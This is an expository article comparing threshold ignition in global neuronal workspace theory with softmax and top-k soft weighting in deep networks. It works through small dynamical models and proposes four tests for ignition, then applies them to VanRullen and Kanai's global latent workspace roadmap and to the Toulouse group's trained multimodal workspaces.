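# Engineered global workspaces in deep learning: threshold ignition or soft weighting

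## What a global workspace is, and how ignition differs from soft weighting

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind made up of many specialised processes comes to act on one piece of information at a time. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars published it in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. Its central idea is the global workspace, a shared space of limited capacity through which specialist modules, each handling one kind of input or operation, exchange information. Whatever occupies the workspace becomes available to all the modules at once, which Baars calls broadcast.

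Ten years later, a group around the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the idea into a theory about neurons. More recently, deep-learning researchers have begun to build artificial networks on the same plan, with trained networks as the specialists and a small set of shared vectors as the workspace. Any such system needs a way for information to enter the workspace. In the neuronal theory, this happens through what Dehaene and Changeux call ignition, in which activity jumps to a widespread, all-or-none state and then sustains itself. Deep learning usually uses soft weighting, which mixes all the candidates in proportions that change smoothly with their scores. Both can produce a clear winner, so they can look alike from the outside, but they can be distinguished mathematically.

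### Baars's theory

Baars borrowed the idea of a global workspace from artificial intelligence. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces it to the modelling groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In those groups' work, a global workspace was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. Baars thought it could explain why the stream of conscious thought is serial and narrow, even though the nervous system does most of its work unconsciously, in parallel and with enormous capacity.

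His answer was that the narrow stream is the workspace and the parallel machinery is the population of specialists. One specialist might recognise faces and another track where the body is in space. Each works on its own, without direct access to what most of the others are doing. The workspace connects them. In a passage from his 1988 book, quoted at the start of the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), Baars compares it to a classroom blackboard and a community's television station. Specialists compete for access to it and can also cooperate. Baars and Franklin (2003) list, among the theory's minimal assumptions, a collection of distributed specialised networks, a fleeting memory whose contents go out to many of them, and the use of that memory to integrate inputs that compete and cooperate.

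Baars and colleagues compare broadcasting the workspace's contents to a fire alarm. The alarm goes to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond, and each person interprets it according to local conditions. For the brain, they give the example of a hypothetical unconscious snake detector. When a person becomes conscious of a bush in strong sunlight, the detector receives the same picture and can distinguish a snake from the shadow of a branch, although it had no part in putting the bush into the workspace.

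The capacity limit makes modules compete, and accounts of the theory describe its size slightly differently. Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides from the Collège de France, allows only one coalition of processors into the workspace at a time. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes conscious experience as singular and sequential but carrying a small number of items. In an engineered workspace, the first description calls for a single slot, while the second permits several.

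Specialists, competition, limited capacity and broadcast leave open how the competition ends. The workspace might take up one message whole, or a blend of several in which the strongest has the most weight. Baars (2013) defines a global workspace, in both brains and computing, as "a functional hub of binding and propagation", which fits either outcome. In the 2021 paper, Baars uses "ignition" to mean a two-way broadcast in which the receivers signal back to the source. He also describes abrupt transitions in the cortex from fragmented to coherent activity, so he does not oppose the idea of sudden entry. But the abruptness comes from the neuronal version of the theory, and whether a global workspace requires it remains in dispute.

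### The neuronal version and its ignition

In the global neuronal workspace model of Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues, most of the cortex consists of specialised processors with local connections. A scattered population of neurons with long axons, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate regions, receives signals from many distant processors and sends signals to them. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) describe ignition as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the subset of these neurons that codes for the current content, while the rest are inhibited.

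Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, break conscious access into conditions that carry over more easily to machines. Perceptual neurons must represent the information explicitly. That representation must last long enough and be intense enough to reach a second stage of processing. The resulting brain-wide assembly must then "ignite" into a self-sustaining, reverberating state.

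The clearest demonstration is a computer simulation in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005). It modelled four levels of cortex, from a sensory level A up to an associative level D. Each level had separate columns of 120 spiking neurons for two rival stimuli. Fast connections ran upwards and slower ones ran back down. In an isolated column, activity ended almost as soon as the stimulus did. In the full network, a very brief stimulus also produced only a short wave travelling upwards. But when the stimulus lasted beyond a critical duration, the higher levels became active enough to re-excite the lower ones, and the whole assembly kept firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds.

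The critical duration depended on how alert the network was, which a single input current controlled. A stimulus of 5 milliseconds could be enough at the most alert of three settings, but it took 15 at the middle setting and more than 30 at the least alert. When the current was lower still, even long, intense stimuli failed. Dehaene and Changeux also ran one 15-millisecond stimulus a hundred times at an intermediate setting. The neurons fired in two peaks, an early one from the upward wave and a later one from the feedback. The early peak appeared in most runs. The later peak was usually either missing or strong and prolonged, so its firing rates formed two separate clusters.

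The later peak depended on the downward connections. Disabling them abolished it but left the early peak, and activity then lasted only in proportion to the stimulus. Weakening them raised the critical duration until no stimulus could ignite the network. The ignited state ended because active neurons gradually tire (spike-rate adaptation). When Dehaene and Changeux switched adaptation off, the activity continued more or less indefinitely. They say the figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on their choice of parameters, but the general property is that the network determines how long the activity lasts. Every stimulus shorter than about 230 milliseconds that ignited it produced activity of roughly the same length.

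An ignited assembly also prevented its competitor from igniting. The network sometimes ignited spontaneously. When the second stimulus arrived during such an episode, it produced a brief upward wave of activity that died away. When it arrived before or after the episode, it caused ignition normally, and if it came just before, the spontaneous episode did not happen.

This is a very small and simplified network, built to support the theory, but there is also evidence from brains. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) reports that when a flashed image is followed by a second one that masks it, people see the first only if the interval exceeds a threshold of about 50 milliseconds. Mashour and colleagues describe recordings by van Vugt and colleagues from monkeys that had to report faint visual stimuli. Stimuli that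 the monkeys missed could still evoke strong early responses in visual cortex, but only a brief, decaying response in prefrontal cortex. Reported stimuli set off sudden, strong and sustained prefrontal activity, and so did false alarms, when the monkey reported a stimulus that was not there. The false alarms are hard to explain if prefrontal activity simply follows the strength of the stimulus, but they are what one would expect of a system with a threshold that noise can occasionally push it across.

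### Softmax, temperature and top-k

In deep learning, the mechanism that selects which information gets through is called attention. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020), which proposed building a workspace from deep networks, describes attention as a match between queries and keys. One part of a network produces a query vector, each candidate has a key vector, and the degree of match determines what passes to the next stage. The paper warns that "attention" means something different in neuroscience.

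The step from matching scores to a selection is usually a softmax. Given scores s_1 to s_n, it assigns candidate i the weight

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / [exp(s_1 / T) + ... + exp(s_n / T)]

and the output is the sum of the candidates' contents, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. T is the temperature, which sets how much a difference in scores matters. Take three modules with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 5 they flatten to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and at T = 0.25 the leader takes 0.98. So a softmax can come arbitrarily close to choosing one winner, and this is soft weighting even when the result looks hard.

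Adding the same amount to every score leaves softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. A softmax responds only to differences between candidates, and it divides the whole workspace among them even when all of them are weak. In the ignition model, a weak stimulus can fail to ignite, and then nothing enters the workspace. An engineer can approximate that failure by adding an empty candidate with a fixed score, which takes most of the weight unless a real candidate scores higher.

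Top-k selection keeps the k candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest, sometimes applying a softmax to those it keeps. With k = 1 and a rival at 0.50, raising a candidate's score from 0.49 to 0.51 takes it from contributing nothing to contributing everything. This jump is a real discontinuity, which a softmax approaches as its temperature goes to zero. But the jump happens where the candidate ties with its rival, so its location moves with the rival's score. Top-k also carries no state from one step to the next, so a candidate that drops back to 0.49 loses its place immediately, no matter how long it was selected.

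### A unit that excites itself

The smallest system that does ignite is a single unit that receives its own output. Let x be its activity, between 0 and 1, and let I be the input from outside. At each step

x_next = S(x + I), where S(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8(u − 0.5)))

S is an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 while u is well below 0.5, equals 0.5 at u = 0.5, and approaches 1 as u increases further.

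With no input, the unit has three fixed points, values of x that the update rule leaves unchanged: about 0.021, exactly 0.5 and about 0.979. Whether each is stable depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a small change grows or shrinks after one trip round the loop. Here the gain equals the slope of S at the fixed point, which is 8x(1 − x). At 0.021 and 0.979 the gain is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At 0.5 the gain is 2, so a small disturbance doubles. An activity of 0.51 becomes 0.52, then 0.54, and keeps rising to the high state. The middle fixed point therefore separates two stable ones. Having two stable states under the same input is called bistability.

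A steady input of 0.1 shifts the low state up to about 0.063, and the unit stays there while the input is on. When the input is switched off, activity returns to 0.021 within a few steps. A smooth response curve could produce the same rise and return.

As I grows, the low fixed point rises and the watershed falls until they merge. This happens where the loop gain equals one, so 8x(1 − x) = 1, which gives x = 0.146. For that x to be a fixed point, S(x + I) must equal 0.146, which requires x + I = 0.280. The critical input is therefore about 0.133. Above it the low state no longer exists, and the unit settles in the high state. Raising I by 0.04, to 0.14, moves the activity from 0.06 to about 0.99.

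When the input stops, the unit settles at 0.979 and stays there. Because the curve is symmetric, turning the unit off takes a negative input beyond −0.133. Between −0.133 and 0.133, the activity depends on both the current input and the unit's previous state. At I = 0.1, it is 0.063 if the unit was off before and 0.991 if it was on. This is hysteresis, which means that switching a state off takes a different input level than switching it on.

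The duration of the input matters too, as it did in the simulated cortex. With an input of 0.2, activity climbs from rest through 0.10, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.41 to 0.70 on the fifth step. If the input ends after four steps, activity has reached only 0.41, which is below the watershed, and the unit falls back to rest. If it ends after five, the unit continues to the high state without further input and stays there.

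Unlike the brain model, the unit stays on permanently, but a small addition fixes this. If tiredness acts as a negative input whose size grows by 0.01 for every step the unit stays on, it passes 0.133 after 14 steps. The high state then ceases to exist, and the unit drops to its low state shortly afterwards. The length of the episode now depends on the rate of tiring and not on the stimulus, as Dehaene and Changeux found.

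Exclusivity requires at least two units. If two such units inhibit each other with strength 0.3, each subtracts 0.3 times its own activity from the other's input. From rest, either one ignites at an input of about 0.14, but while one is on, the other needs about 0.42. An input of 0.3, which would have ignited the second unit before the first came on, now barely moves it. An input above 0.42 ignites it and turns the first one off.

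### Why a steep curve is not enough

For two candidates the softmax simplifies to

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2) / T))

which is the same S-shaped curve. With T = 1/8, a first score of x + I and a second fixed at 0.5, it is exactly the function S. The self-exciting unit is a two-way softmax whose output returns as part of its own score.

Without that return path, lowering the temperature only steepens the curve. If one candidate leads its rival by 0.1 in score, its weight is 0.525 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 0.1, and 0.99995 at T = 0.01. The slope at the tie is 1/(4T), which grows without bound as T approaches zero. But each pair of scores still gives exactly one weight, so if a candidate's score rises slowly past its rival's and then falls again, the weight retraces the same path. This rules out bistability and hysteresis.

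With the return path, temperature also sets the largest possible loop gain, which is again 1/(4T). At T = 1/8 this maximum is 2, and the unit has two stable states. Above T = 1/4 the gain stays below one everywhere, so the loop is a contraction, meaning that any two trajectories under the same input converge and the effect of the starting state dies out. Knowing that a design uses a softmax, and at what temperature, is therefore not enough to tell whether it can ignite. One also has to know whether the selected content feeds back into the scores that selected it, and how strongly. A network that processes each input in a single forward pass and carries nothing over cannot ignite in this sense, however sharp its selection.

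### Four tests

These differences yield four questions for any workspace, natural or engineered.

1. **Threshold.** Raise the strength of one candidate in small steps while the others stay fixed. Does its presence in the workspace jump, or does it grow smoothly?
2. **Amplification.** Does feedback make the winner stronger than its input alone would make it?
3. **Persistence.** Remove the input and let the system keep running. Does the content stay, and for a time that the input did not set?
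4. **History.** Give the system the same present input after two different pasts. Does it end in different states?

In the threshold test, a steep smooth curve looks like a jump if it is sampled coarsely, and a true jump looks smooth after averaging over noisy trials, because only some trials near the threshold ignite. Looking at single runs, as Dehaene and Changeux did with their hundred repetitions, distinguishes a jump from a smooth curve. The results of an all-or-none process form two clusters, and the proportion in each shifts as the input grows, while those of a graded process form a single cluster that moves. A sharp onset is also not enough to show ignition. In the same simulations, rhythmic activity appeared at a precise level of the alertness current, but its amplitude then grew continuously from zero. Dehaene and Changeux distinguished that transition from ignition, in which firing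 rates and synchrony jump together.

The best way to measure amplification is to compare the self-exciting unit's activity with and without its feedback loop. Given an input of 0.14, the unit reaches 0.99 with the loop intact, but only 0.06 when the feedback is fixed at its resting activity of 0.021. Disabling the downward connections in the cortical model was the same experiment. A softmax can widen the gap between the winner and the losers, but it cannot amplify the winner's content because no weight exceeds one.

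One way to run the history test is to raise an input's strength and then lower it, and see whether the content leaves the workspace at the same level at which it entered. The other is to present a competitor while something already occupies the workspace, and compare the result with presenting the same competitor to an empty workspace.

| System | Threshold | Amplification | Persistence | History |
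|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cortex of Dehaene and Changeux | Yes, a critical duration and intensity | Yes, a later firing peak from feedback | Yes, 200–300 ms | Yes, an ignited state blocks a rival |
| Self-exciting unit | Yes, at an input of 0.133 | Yes | Yes, until something turns it off | Yes, on above 0.133, off below −0.133 |
| Softmax at low temperature, no feedback | Steep but continuous | Only relative to rivals | No | No |
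| Top-k, no feedback | Jump at a tie with a rival | No | No | No |
| Memory buffer | No | No | Yes, by storage | Yes, it holds the last thing written |

### Feedback and storage

The last row of the table is a warning. Computers hold information easily, and an engineered workspace that keeps its content after the input has gone may simply have a memory. A typical buffer follows the rule

m_next = (1 − g) m + g v

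where m is the stored value, v is a new value on offer, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. With the gate open (g = 1) the buffer takes the new value, and with the gate shut (g = 0) it keeps the old one. While the gate is shut, every value of m is a fixed point and the loop gain is exactly one. The buffer has a continuum of resting states where the self-exciting unit has two.

This makes the two kinds of persistence easy to tell apart in principle. A buffer set to 0.3 stays at 0.3, whereas the self-exciting unit falls to 0.021 from 0.3 and climbs to 0.979 from 0.7. If a disturbance pushes the unit down from its high state to 0.9, it returns to 0.96 on the next step and then to its resting value. A buffer pushed down to 0.9 stays there. Feedback pulls activity towards one of a few preferred states, while storage preserves whatever arrived, including errors. A partly open gate is an intermediate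 case. At g = 0.1 with no new input, the content shrinks by a tenth at each step, so about a third of the original value remains after ten steps, whatever that value was.

A harder case is a buffer with a rule for writing, such as a program that copies a message into the workspace only if its score exceeds a fixed value, then keeps it until the next one qualifies. The program passes three of the four tests, because it has a threshold, its content persists, and its state depends on the past. It could be called ignition without saying anything false about its behaviour. But it lacks amplification, because the modules that receive the message do nothing to strengthen or sustain it. Cutting the downward connections in the simulated cortex ended the sustained activity, whereas cutting the connections from the workspace to the modules in the program leaves the message in place.

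## The global latent workspace proposed by VanRullen and Kanai

VanRullen and Kanai's global latent workspace is a roadmap for building a workspace out of deep networks, not a working system. They argue that all the components already exist separately in deep learning, and they describe how to join them. The design has a feedback loop at its centre, so ignition is at least possible in it.

### The modules and the space between them

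The proposal starts with two or more networks, each already trained for its own task, such as recognising objects, producing speech or controlling a robot arm. Each network has a latent space, the vector space in which it encodes its inputs. Networks trained separately have unrelated latent spaces, so a language network cannot use a vision network's vector for "tiger". The global latent workspace is an additional latent space, separate from the networks' own, through which vectors are translated from one network's latent space to another's.

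VanRullen and Kanai take the training method from machine translation. All languages describe the same world, so the words for cat and dog should be closer to each other than to the word for machine in any language's vector space. A network can use this shared geometry to align two languages without any matched sentences. It is trained for cycle-consistency, which means that translating from language A to language B and back should return the original. The same objective could link modules whose data never occur together. For example, a position in a video game has no particular smell, yet a person can still sense that a bad position "stinks". Where paired data do exist, such as the sight and sound of one animal, VanRullen and Kanai would train on them as well.

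The shared space should have about as many dimensions as one module's latent space, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all the modules' latent spaces combined. It can therefore hold the contents of one module but not of all of them at once.

### How content gets in

The workspace holds an internal copy of each module's latent space. Connecting a module clamps its latent space to this copy, so that a change in either appears in the other.

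Attention controls which modules connect to the workspace. If the workspace includes a representation of the current task, that representation can emit a query, and a module connects when the key for its current content matches. Exceptionally strong or surprising inputs have what VanRullen and Kanai call a "master key", which gives access whatever the query is, much as a loud noise can capture someone's attention in the middle of a task.

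The shared space then automatically broadcasts the new content by translating it into every other module's format and placing each translation in that module's internal copy. Only connected modules receive their translation and act on it. In VanRullen and Kanai's example, the vision module recognises a tiger, and the language system's vector for "tiger" and a motor plan for running away appear in the workspace. The system runs only if its motor module is connected at that moment, and it says "tiger" only if its speech module is. The unused translations stay in the workspace as available but inactive associations. VanRullen and Kanai compare them to the "penumbra" of consciousness, Francis Crick and Christof Koch's term for neural activity that results from the current conscious state but is not part of it.

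### What the roadmap says about ignition

VanRullen and Kanai, like Dehaene and Changeux, describe ignition in the brain as all-or-none. They suggest that ignition in their own design might be the exchange of activity between the internal copies and the shared space. Each copy receives a translation and sends activity back, which may change the shared space, which changes the copies again, "reverberating ad infinitum" inside the workspace. They also say that top-down pathways in the modules, of the kind a network needs to generate images or speech, may be key to explaining ignition.

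VanRullen and Kanai describe the reverberation as long-range, long-lasting and recurrent. They omit the all-or-none property, and they give no update equation, threshold or simulation that could produce it. Whether the reverberation would start with a jump depends on its loop gain, which can be estimated from what the roadmap says about training.

### The gain of one round trip

Let e_V and e_L be the networks that carry visual and linguistic content into the shared space, and d_V and d_L the networks that carry it out again. A visual vector x that goes to language and back becomes

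R(x) = d_V(e_L(d_L(e_V(x))))

and cycle-consistency training reduces the average squared difference between R(x) and x. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), which describes a later trained version, uses a loss of this form for images and labels of digits.

If training succeeds, R(x) = x for all familiar inputs. A small difference between two familiar inputs therefore comes back from the round trip unchanged, so the loop gain is one in directions that lead from one familiar input to another. Starting the trip in the shared space gives the same gain, since it is the same loop entered at another point. The objective does not constrain the gain in directions that lead away from familiar inputs.

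A loop with a gain of one preserves whatever enters it. If the vision module has learned from scenes at dusk as well as at noon, a faint tiger stays faint and a vivid one stays vivid, however many times it goes around the loop. The loop acts like the memory buffer with its gate shut, but is built from translators. It has persistence but no threshold or amplification. Cycle-consistency works against amplification. With no outside input, the self-exciting unit turns an activity of 0.3 into 0.17 in one step and 0.7 into 0.83. Both changes help it ignite, and both would count as errors in a cycle-consistency loss.

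This assumes that the module copies its content into the workspace once, as the roadmap describes. If it instead added the same amount on every trip around the loop, a loop gain of 0.9 would build the total up to ten times that amount. This amplification would be proportional to the input, so there would still be no threshold.

Training leaves small errors, which matter when the gain is near one. At a gain of 0.99 the content halves in 69 trips, and at 1.01 it doubles in 70. Similarly, Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that the brain stores horizontal eye position as a line of fixed points, which learning can produce by precisely tuning positive feedback.

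For ignition, the round trip would have to shrink weak content and enlarge stronger content, up to some ceiling. Let a be the strength of the content, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each trip follows

a_next = a + k a (a − 0.3)(1 − a)

With k = 0 this is perfect cycle-consistency. With k = 1, zero and full strength are both stable, and content fades toward zero if it starts below 0.3 and grows toward full strength if it starts above. For example, content that enters at 0.2 falls below 0.1 in six round trips, while content that enters at 0.4 passes 0.9 in nine.

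In this example any positive k, however small, creates the threshold. With k = 0.01, each trip changes the strength by at most 0.001, an error that could easily remain after training. Content starting at 0.4 would still reach 0.9, but it would take about 840 trips. If the system ran only ten trips per stimulus, it would look like a buffer. So a trained workspace might have a threshold that nobody designed, and whether it mattered would depend on how many trips the system makes per stimulus, which the roadmap does not specify.

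### Loops that researchers have run

The closest precedent is the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from an internal code. Feeding its output back in as the next input creates a loop like translation and back-translation.

Seung's *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* studied such loops long before anyone proposed a latent workspace, and called the patterns that survive in them "reverberating". Seung found that training a network only to retain its examples works if the internal code is small. If the code is as large as the input and the units are linear, the network can meet the objective by copying. Every input is then a fixed point, and the network has learned nothing. VanRullen and Kanai's shared space is at least about as large as one module's latent space, so the network could also learn to copy whenever only a single module is connected.

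Seung's remedy was to blank out a 9-by-9 patch of a 16-by-16 image of a handwritten digit and train the network to restore the whole image. A network that only copies its input cannot do this. The training gives each stored pattern a wide basin of attraction, meaning that the loop carries many different starting points to that pattern. Even so, the trained network had many directions with a gain close to one. Seung took this as evidence that it held a continuous family of digit shapes, along which the state would drift only slowly.

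Training on undamaged examples can also produce basins. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a very large autoencoder on 500 small photographs until its error was below 10⁻⁸. The loop gain at each photograph (the eigenvalues of the network's derivative) was below one in every direction, so each photograph was an attractor, a fixed point to which nearby states return. Iterating the network from corrupted photographs often restored the originals, though some inputs ended at a different, similar-looking photograph.

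This seems to contradict the argument for a gain of one, but the two cases differ in their data. A network trained on 500 isolated photographs has to reproduce each one exactly, but training doesn't constrain its output between them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that some networks reproduce an example perfectly without making it an attractor, so whether attractors form depends on which solution training finds. A dense, varied stream of inputs leaves much smaller gaps between examples, so a workspace trained on one is more constrained.

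There is evidence for a range of outcomes between these cases. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, argue that ordinary training tends to push the gain of an autoencoder below one near its training data, because of the usual starting weights, penalties on large weights, and training with noise or masking. They trained 30 autoencoders with internal codes of 2 to 512 dimensions. Those with codes of 2 to 16 dimensions tended to store training images as attractors, while those with larger codes reconstructed new images better and had attractors that covered more of the space. A translator that generalizes well is therefore likely to be closer to a buffer than one that generalizes poorly, though probably not a perfect buffer.

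*Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) shows that very wide two-layer networks can fail to form attractors when the input vectors are short, because some gains are exactly one. They do form attractors when the vectors are long, as the largest gain falls towards a half. But all the training inputs within each network had the same length, so the result compares networks trained at different scales. It does not show the required contrast between weak and strong content, in which a single network lets faint inputs fade while it strengthens vivid ones.

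Attractors alone would not be enough for ignition. An ignition threshold also needs a resting state with its own basin, so that weak input dies away. The network with 500 stored photographs seems to have had no other attractors, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues found none when they started it from 40,000 unseen images and 20,000 samples of random noise. A workspace with this property would turn even slight noise into a complete memory. Training on blank inputs, or on faint inputs with a blank as the target, might create a resting state, but cycle-consistency alone does not require one.

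The nearest experiment to the proposed reverberation uses CycleGAN, a pair of image translators trained with a cycle-consistency loss, which *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) cites as a precedent. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) ran the version that turns horses into zebras and back for 200 round trips with its weights fixed. The images tended to settle into textures or stripes that depended on the starting image but no longer showed the horse. Vats and colleagues did not vary the strength of the starting image, so the experiment cannot show whether there is a threshold.

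Without cycle-consistency training the loss of content is worse. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a separate model that describes images, and ran the loop 700 times for 100 steps each. The prompts were diverse, but the runs ended in about a dozen motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors. One run that began with a prime minister reading strategy documents ended in a luxurious red room. A workspace that reverberated like this would sustain activity, but after enough steps its content might have changed into something else.

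### The decision to connect

The other possible source of all-or-none behaviour is attention, since the roadmap describes modules as either connected or disconnected. If modules connect only when their match exceeds a fixed cut-off, entry is abrupt but involves no amplification, as in the program that copies high-scoring messages. If the matches are weighted by a softmax, as is usual in the attention that VanRullen and Kanai borrow, entry is gradual. The master key is ambiguous in the same way. "Exceptionally strong" implies a cut-off, but a bonus that rises smoothly with salience would also make entry gradual.

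The roadmap does contain a path that could make the connection sustain itself. The query comes from the workspace, and the tiger is now in the workspace. If its presence turns the query towards danger, the vision module's key matches better than before, which holds the connection in place. To put numbers on this, let c be the strength of the connection between 0 and 1, m the match before the tiger has any influence, and r the amount that a full connection adds to the match. With a cut-off θ and a temperature T,

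c_next = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + r c − θ) / T))

This is the self-exciting unit again, with a maximum loop gain of r/(4T). If r exceeds 4T, there is a range of m in which a brief master key could switch the connection on and leave it on. Training would determine r, but VanRullen and Kanai list the objective for training attention as an open question. Their candidates include self-prediction and reward. VanRullen later worked on attention with Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026).

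An experimenter with a working version could separate the two sources. With the tiger in the workspace, they would remove the picture, reset and disconnect the vision module, then cut the path from the internal copies back to the shared space. If the content fades faster than it does with the path intact, the reverberation was holding it. In a separate run, they would leave that path intact and fix the query at its value from before the tiger appeared. If the vision module now disconnects while the picture is still there, the tiger's effect on the query was keeping the module connected.

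## Trained latent workspaces: fusing senses and routing operations

VanRullen's group in Toulouse has since built working parts of the design that VanRullen and Kanai proposed. VanRullen explains in *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l’Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne* that global workspace theory may still be right when a brain experiment contradicts it, because researchers may have matched its parts to the wrong neural processes. An artificial workspace avoids this problem because its builders decide which part plays which role. They can also measure whether the architecture helps with a task.

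Four of the group's systems successively add translation between two modules, blending of their contents, learned attention, and repeated steps. The group does not claim that any of them ignites, but the last two have, or could easily be given, the kind of feedback loop that ignition needs.

### Translating with few matched pairs

In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen connect one vision module to one language module. The vision module is a variational autoencoder (VAE) that compresses each image into 12 numbers. The language input is either a list of attributes, such as shape, position and colour, or an English sentence, which the language model BERT encodes and a second VAE compresses. Devillers and colleagues train these modules separately, then freeze them before training the workspace.

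Each module then gets an encoder into the workspace and a decoder out of it, both small feedforward networks. Let e_v and d_v be the pair for vision, and e_t and d_t the pair for text. For an image x and its description y, training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- **Translation:** d_t(e_v(x)) should equal y, and d_v(e_t(y)) should equal x.
- **Contrastive:** e_v(x) and e_t(y) should point in the same direction if x and y match, and at right angles if they don't.
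- **Demi-cycle:** d_v(e_v(x)) should equal x, and likewise for text.
- **Full cycle:** the roadmap's round trip, d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))), should return x, and likewise for text.

Only the translation and contrastive losses need matched pairs, but the cycle losses alone would leave the mapping ambiguous. For example, if a network has to map the letters a, b and c to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, any one-to-one mapping allows it to recover each letter from its number. Adding the matched pairs a-1 and c-3 leaves only the mapping in which b is 2.

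The choice of losses also determines whether the network has a shared space at all. With translation alone, an encoder and a decoder can merge into one direct function from images to text, and the intermediate vector for an image need not resemble the one for its matching text. The contrastive loss aligns these vectors, but a model trained only on that loss, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has no decoders and so cannot broadcast. Devillers and colleagues therefore count a two-module network as having a workspace only if it has alignment and at least one of the other three properties.

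Their main dataset, Simple Shapes, has 500,000 small images with descriptions. Each image shows an egg, a triangle or a diamond on a black background. They trained versions of the system on 50 to 500,000 matched pairs. With the cycle losses, 5,000 pairs gave about the same translation quality between images and attribute lists as 30,000 pairs without them. For English sentences, the cycle losses reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 4.5. On a second dataset, rendered factory scenes in which only a table changes, the reduction was about sevenfold for attributes and 4.3-fold for English.

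Ablations that remove one or more losses separate the two benefits. Without the cycle losses, the system needs more pairs. Without an alignment constraint, it still translates, but the image and text vectors in the workspace no longer match. This mismatch matters when a later task switches from one sense to the other. Devillers and colleagues trained a classifier on images to pick the odd one out of three objects, then gave it text vectors. Only the versions trained for alignment still performed well.

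In another test, the system had to name a shape by matching its image to averaged sentence vectors. Accuracy was 98.6% with all four losses, 97.5% with translation and contrastive losses, and 87.2% with the contrastive loss alone. Models trained on real photographs and captions also did better with all the losses. A simple classifier using the workspace identified 55.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 50.3% when the models were trained with the contrastive loss alone. Devillers and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the one-point difference in the shape test could be chance.

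They say that the model is not yet a full implementation of the theory. It has two modules and only one writes at a time, so there is no competition and no need for attention. The system also has no recurrence. They list competition, attention and recurrence as extensions.

It fails all four tests for ignition because it has neither a selection mechanism nor a state. The experimenter chooses which module writes to the workspace. If the triangle in the image gradually darkens, the workspace vector moves gradually towards the vector for a darker triangle, and no separate variable represents how strongly the triangle is present. Nothing maintains the vector after the image is removed. The same image always produces the same vector, regardless of what came before it.

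### Blending two inputs

Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, let two modules write to the workspace at once. If g_v and g_a are the encoded vectors from an image module and an attribute module, the workspace holds

z = tanh(α_v g_v + α_a g_a), with α_v ≥ 0, α_a ≥ 0 and α_v + α_a = 1

The tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the sum inside the tanh is a convex combination, which lies on the line segment between the two vectors. Maytié and colleagues keep the earlier losses and add a fusion loss, which trains the decoders to recover each module's vector from a blend.

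They test blending by giving the two modules contradictory inputs. The attributes describe a small red egg, while the image shows an egg of a different colour and size. With all the weight on one input, the decoded picture follows that input. With equal weights, the workspace produces an egg of intermediate colour and size. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulated cortex, the ignited stimulus would have blocked the other from the workspace.

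Maytié and colleagues then freeze the workspace, fix both weights at 0.5 and use the workspace vector as input to a reinforcement-learning agent, GW-Dreamer. As in the existing Dreamer method, the agent learns a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) and practises on the model's predictions. The world model here is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. It uses the workspace vector and the latest action to predict the next workspace vector, the reward and whether the episode is over. During practice, the agent gets a real observation only at the start, and the world model then runs on its own predictions.

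The agent must move a shape to the centre of the image and turn it to point upwards. Each action moves the shape one pixel or turns it about 5.6 degrees. Maytié and colleagues measured how many environment steps each agent needed to reach 75% of the best return any agent achieved. PPO, the other baseline, is a standard algorithm that learns without a world model.

| Agent | Input | Steps needed |
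|---|---|---|
| PPO | Images only | Just under 1,000,000 |
| VAE-PPO | Both VAE vectors, side by side | 400,000 |
| GW-PPO | Workspace vector | 200,000 |
| Dreamer and VAE-Dreamer | Both modalities, without a workspace | About 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | Workspace vector | About 20,000 |

The comparison with VAE-Dreamer is the most informative, since both agents work with compressed vectors and a world model, and the main difference is the workspace. However, the group had trained the workspace on randomly sampled observations before the agent took its first step. GW-Dreamer's final return was also slightly lower than the original Dreamer's, and all the results come from one simple environment.

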